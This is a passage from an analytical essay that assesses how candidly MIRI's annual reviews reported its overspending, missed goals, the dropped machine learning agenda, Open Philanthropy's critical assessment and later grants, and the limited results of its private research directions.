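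Much of the overspending in 2018 was deliberate. The 2017 fundraiser left MIRI with far more money than it expected, and it found more ways to use it. MIRI spent about $300,000 on securing and renovating a new office, including two months' rent before it could move in. It also spent about $170,000 on research internships and $54,000 on grants to two people who were retraining to work on AI safety. Most of the remaining extra money for programmes was spent on the workshops for programmers. MIRI also raised the pay of some staff who had been earning well below market rates.

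The original $2.8 million was an estimate of what MIRI would spend if its hiring plan succeeded. Most of the extra money went to finding researchers and giving them somewhere to work. It didn't go to faster growth than planned, since MIRI had hired three of the ten people it wanted by the end of 2018. In late November 2018, Bourgon expected total spending of $3.5 million, which was still too low.

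The tax return shows about $90,000 less spending than the review. Bourgon had explained in advance that he counted the full cost of a renovation in 2018, whereas accountants treat a renovation as an asset and spread its cost over several years.

For 2019 he projected spending of $4.4 million to $5.5 million, excluding one-off costs such as moving offices. He attributed nearly all of the uncertainty to how many researchers MIRI would hire. MIRI spent more than the top of the range despite falling short of its hiring target. In a footnote to the December 2019 fundraiser post, he acknowledged the overrun and added that the figure was in line with the higher end of estimates he had revised internally early that year.

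Because of the overspending, MIRI also fell short of its rule of thumb for fundraising, which was to raise enough each year to pay for the next. The $5.1 million it raised in 2018 would have covered the $4.8 million it expected to spend in 2019, but not the $6.05 million in spending it reported on that year's tax return. Contributions in 2019 were $4.55 million, according to ProPublica, so MIRI had to draw on its reserves. Bourgon explained the 2018 overspend category by category in his review, but there was no review for 2019.

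## Which shortfalls the reviews admitted and which they left out

### Admissions with a cause and a remedy

Muehlhauser's posts about 2013 contain the reviews' fullest admissions. In the operations post, he took responsibility for the lack of progress on measurement and experiments, gave two causes and listed what he was changing.

One cause was the executive time spent on new office systems. Muehlhauser had even run the logistics at some of the research workshops to make sure they went well, and he now thought he should have delegated this, even if others did it slightly worse.

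The other cause was that he had set no deadlines for the work on measurement. Working out how to measure progress had seemed too abstract for a deadline, and MIRI's everyday work usually felt more urgent. He called these "poor reasons" and said he would delegate more, put measurement ahead of some other projects and set regular deadlines for it. These remedies were specific enough for readers to check. But in his post on strategic research, within two months, he still had no quantitative measure for any of MIRI's five aims. The first regular ratings of research progress came in the review of 2015, after he had left.

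He was more careful about evidence in MIRI's outreach post. He distinguished direct outreach, which presented MIRI's own mission, from indirect outreach, which presented ideas that might lead people towards it, such as effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible). He judged that talking to people about superintelligent AI at networking events had produced "negligible value". MIRI had tried several ways of presenting its case, but he thought the subject was too far from what newcomers already knew. MIRI also held two events of its own, which drew about 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of the institute. It invited several major journalists to each, but neither event led to a major press story.

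MIRI's staff gave general talks at six places that year, and Muehlhauser knew of donations resulting from only one of them, an effective altruism conference. He hadn't much expected evidence of results from the other talks so soon, but he still counted the lack of it against them. He also reported that the roughly 5,000 likes on MIRI's Facebook page seemed artificially high, for reasons nobody at MIRI understood.

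Muehlhauser's case for indirect outreach is weaker than he made it sound. When someone first gave money or did useful research, he usually asked how they had got involved, and the most common starting point was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction novel. These answers show that the novel reached helpful people, but not that it did so cheaply. Yudkowsky drew a MIRI salary while writing new chapters, and MIRI gave away more than 2,500 printed copies of the opening. Muehlhauser warned that MIRI was still gathering data that might overturn his conclusions, though he expected only slight adjustments.

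Bourgon's reviews have fewer admissions of this kind. The clearest is in MIRI's review of 2016. He repeated Soares's view that the time spent drafting papers and proposals was one of the year's main errors, and said MIRI would spend less time on papers in 2017.

Soares had given this view in October 2016, when MIRI (2016) took public questions and someone asked about its biggest mistake of the past year. He thought it had been important to get the logical induction paper and the machine learning agenda right, but that MIRI could have written less and written it faster. He also suggested that he had made a mistake in explaining MIRI's research to Open Philanthropy, because he had overestimated how many concepts they shared and this had wasted a lot of time. Bourgon then volunteered that he had delegated too little after becoming chief operating officer, which had set back several projects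 by months and delayed the review of 2015. The review of 2016 included only the first of these three mistakes.

The time spent on papers was also more deliberate than the word "error" suggests. In August 2016 MIRI listed writing up its backlog of results as a priority, because it expected papers to attract researchers from other fields. By March 2017 Bourgon had made paper-writing a lower priority. Whether the original choice was wrong depended on how well the papers would attract those researchers.

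### What became of the machine learning agenda

In the 2016 review, Bourgon presented the machine learning agenda as one of the year's main developments. MIRI had run three workshops on it and hired Carey to support Taylor. But Bourgon added that it was not yet clear how tractable the problems were.

The first sign of trouble came in the *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), where MIRI announced that Taylor, who had led the agenda, and LaVictoire, who had helped write it, had left. In the same newsletter, MIRI welcomed four new full-time researchers and said its research priorities had shifted somewhat to reflect these arrivals and departures.

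Sixteen months after the newsletter, Bourgon covered the subject in two places in MIRI's review of 2017. In the research section, he wrote that MIRI had reduced its focus on the agenda because it had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research. Near the end, while explaining why MIRI had spent less than it forecast, he mentioned that the researchers on the agenda, whom he didn't name, had moved on to other projects on good terms. In the staff section, he listed five people MIRI had hired and nobody who had left.

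In the newsletter, MIRI linked its new priorities to the changes in staff, whereas in the review Bourgon gave tractability as the reason. Both could be true, but a reader who found both passages still couldn't tell which came first. The researchers may have left because the problems were too hard, or the problems may have looked less tractable because the people best placed to solve them had gone. A donor who wanted more work of this kind would need to know, since the sensible response is to fund someone else to try it if the departures came first, but may be to give up on the approach if the problems were too hard.

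Open Philanthropy was a donor of roughly this kind. It funded MIRI in 2016 partly because it thought the machine learning agenda might turn out better than agent foundations. It also worried that Taylor was the only person at MIRI with much hands-on machine learning experience.

### Outside judgement

In mid-2015 MIRI said it was looking for ways to get public feedback from independent researchers on its agenda and early results. Bourgon listed this among the outstanding goals in the review of 2016 and cited Open Philanthropy's assessment in response. The assessment was independent and much of it was public, but Open Philanthropy had set it up to decide on a grant, so MIRI can't take much credit for arranging it. Soares, writing as So8res, had mentioned a separate plan for an independent evaluation of how well MIRI was run, to begin later in 2016 (*All of So8res's Comments + Replies*). Bourgon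 didn't report on that plan in the review of 2016 or the next one.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months and received five results, four of them on logical uncertainty. At its request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. Four of the results were written papers, and each was reviewed by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned anonymous reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey spent about another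 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about proof-checking software that can reason about itself. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

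The advisers also generally doubted that solving the agent foundations problems was crucial for making AI safe. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less sure of its judgement of the research's relevance than of its progress, and some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable.

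Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It had several reasons to give something. Hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values since 2001, when few others paid attention. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring more people into the field, and wanted someone to concentrate on how the standard approaches could go wrong. A minor reason was that MIRI's senior staff deserved something for the time they had spent on the assessment.

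Bourgon wrote in the 2016 review that the assessments were "generally quite critical", and that Open Philanthropy had reservations about both the agenda and MIRI's technical progress. This was accurate, and he linked to the originals. But he didn't mention the larger grant MIRI had missed out on or the comparison with a graduate student. In the fundraising section, he listed the $500,000 grant first among the reasons for a strong year and left out the reservations. He also said he was optimistic that the two organisations would come to agree more about which problems mattered.

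Two of the four papers in the assessment presented the incompatible algorithms behind the top rating MIRI gave its own progress on logical uncertainty in 2015. Most of the outside experts found this work unimpressive.

Soares explained that MIRI considered the discovery that the two approaches were incompatible important, and that neither paper would impress a reviewer much by itself. He said he had told Open Philanthropy in advance that external reviewers had only an 8% chance of thinking one of the papers good on its own, and a 20% chance for the other. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers without time for a long discussion would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the reviews are only weak evidence against its research, but it is also hard to see what an outside review could have shown.

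Gregory Lewis, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the explanation unconvincing. He thought MIRI could hardly have been judged more fairly, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before and Dewey had spent so long on the question. He thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or doing little good research. He added that MIRI should have submitted its best papers by academic standards, because everyone knew that technical quality was the main worry. Garrabrant combined the two approaches into logical induction, which is a partial answer to Lewis because it suggests that splitting the problem had been as useful as MIRI thought. Lewis later lost a $1,000 bet to Carl Shulman, a former MIRI researcher, and took this as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed.

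MIRI's public response was civil. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts had responded to a sample of MIRI's work. In the October question session, he said that MIRI and Open Philanthropy did not yet agree on what their main disagreements were. He thought an important disagreement with Christiano was about how hard it would be to align an AI system without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

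A year later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's page announcing the grant, describes two changes. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had reviewed logical induction very positively, and Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the field, so it was less concerned that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it made the grant because it saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable.

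This grant makes the time MIRI spent on the logical induction paper look less like an error. In 2016 no external reviewer could assess the result, partly because MIRI hadn't written it up. The favourable review came after the paper was out and would probably have been harder to get without it.

In the 2017 annual review, Bourgon reported the first $1.25 million of the grant and noted how much larger it was than the 2016 award, but didn't explain why. He mentioned neither the favourable review nor the remaining scepticism there, though elsewhere in the annual review he linked to a public exchange between Dewey and Soares about the value of MIRI's research.

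### The new research directions

By the time this grant arrived, MIRI was already keeping more of its research private, so outside experts had less to assess. Soares defended nondisclosure by default partly by arguing that writing takes time and that early results are of little use to most readers. He compared MIRI's current work to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. MIRI could also decide later which results to develop and whom to share them with. The policy took the 2016 lesson about paper-writing much further and made another review like the one that won over Open Philanthropy less likely.

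Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst who writes as Larks, faced this problem in his comparison of AI safety charities for 2018. He had supported MIRI, and Bourgon had listed his recommendation among those MIRI received during its 2016 fundraising. Hoskin didn't want donors to push MIRI into publishing something dangerous, and he accepted that secrecy might be necessary. But he didn't think people should get money simply for saying they were doing important secret work. He thought MIRI might equally be keeping quiet because it had failed to produce anything publishable, or because having secrets was fun.

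He considered whether donors could rely on the researchers' character, but he didn't know MIRI, or many other organisations, to be trustworthy enough for that. He also considered whether a few major donors could read the private work and vouch for it, but if MIRI had such an arrangement, it hadn't told him. He printed his decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. He had given to MIRI for many years, but felt he could not keep giving in good faith without more disclosure, and he noted that it already had a large budget and large reserves. Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI, awarding it $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

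In MIRI's review of 2018, Bourgon described progress on the new research directions in a single sentence, calling it "steady and significant" but slower than MIRI would have liked. He partly blamed the usual difficulties of developing software, and added that MIRI was still very excited about the work. Six months earlier, Soares had written that nobody at MIRI expected this research to die soon, and that some hoped it might eventually lead to ways to attack every basic alignment problem.

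A year and a half after the review, MIRI (2020) reported "limited progress". Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, which sought new foundations for AI that did not depend on today's machine learning methods, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He couldn't tell whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved to different experiments.

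MIRI reported this news prominently. Its summary for readers of the forum LessWrong opened with Soares's verdict, and in its newsletter MIRI called the lack of concrete progress its biggest update.

With hindsight, the review of 2018 looks too favourable. In December 2019 MIRI still described its progress as steady, but said it was disappointed with its concrete results so far. Those included whatever it had produced in 2018, so Bourgon could probably have said in May 2019 that there was little to show yet. MIRI was also trying to recruit engineers for these projects when he wrote, which gave him a reason to sound encouraging. And trouble with software is a more comfortable explanation for slow progress than a flaw in the theory, a possibility Soares could not rule out in 2020.

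But the review may have been fair given what MIRI knew at the time. Bourgon had reported that progress was slow, and MIRI (2017) had warned donors in its December fundraiser post that most of the things it tried wouldn't work. Research can also advance steadily for a year and still lead nowhere. In 2020, Soares thought the work was going too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive, so a pace that seemed acceptable in 2018 could look hopeless two years later without anyone having misjudged it.

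The second reading is the more convincing account of what MIRI believed. Soares had set out his hopes at length, and MIRI went well over budget to recruit people for the work. But Bourgon didn't tell donors how few concrete results there were, which they also needed to know.

Because the work was private, a reader in 2019 couldn't check whether there were any results or whether software was really the cause of the delay. Outside experts also couldn't examine the theory, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers had done in 2016, and help Soares work out which of his three explanations was right.
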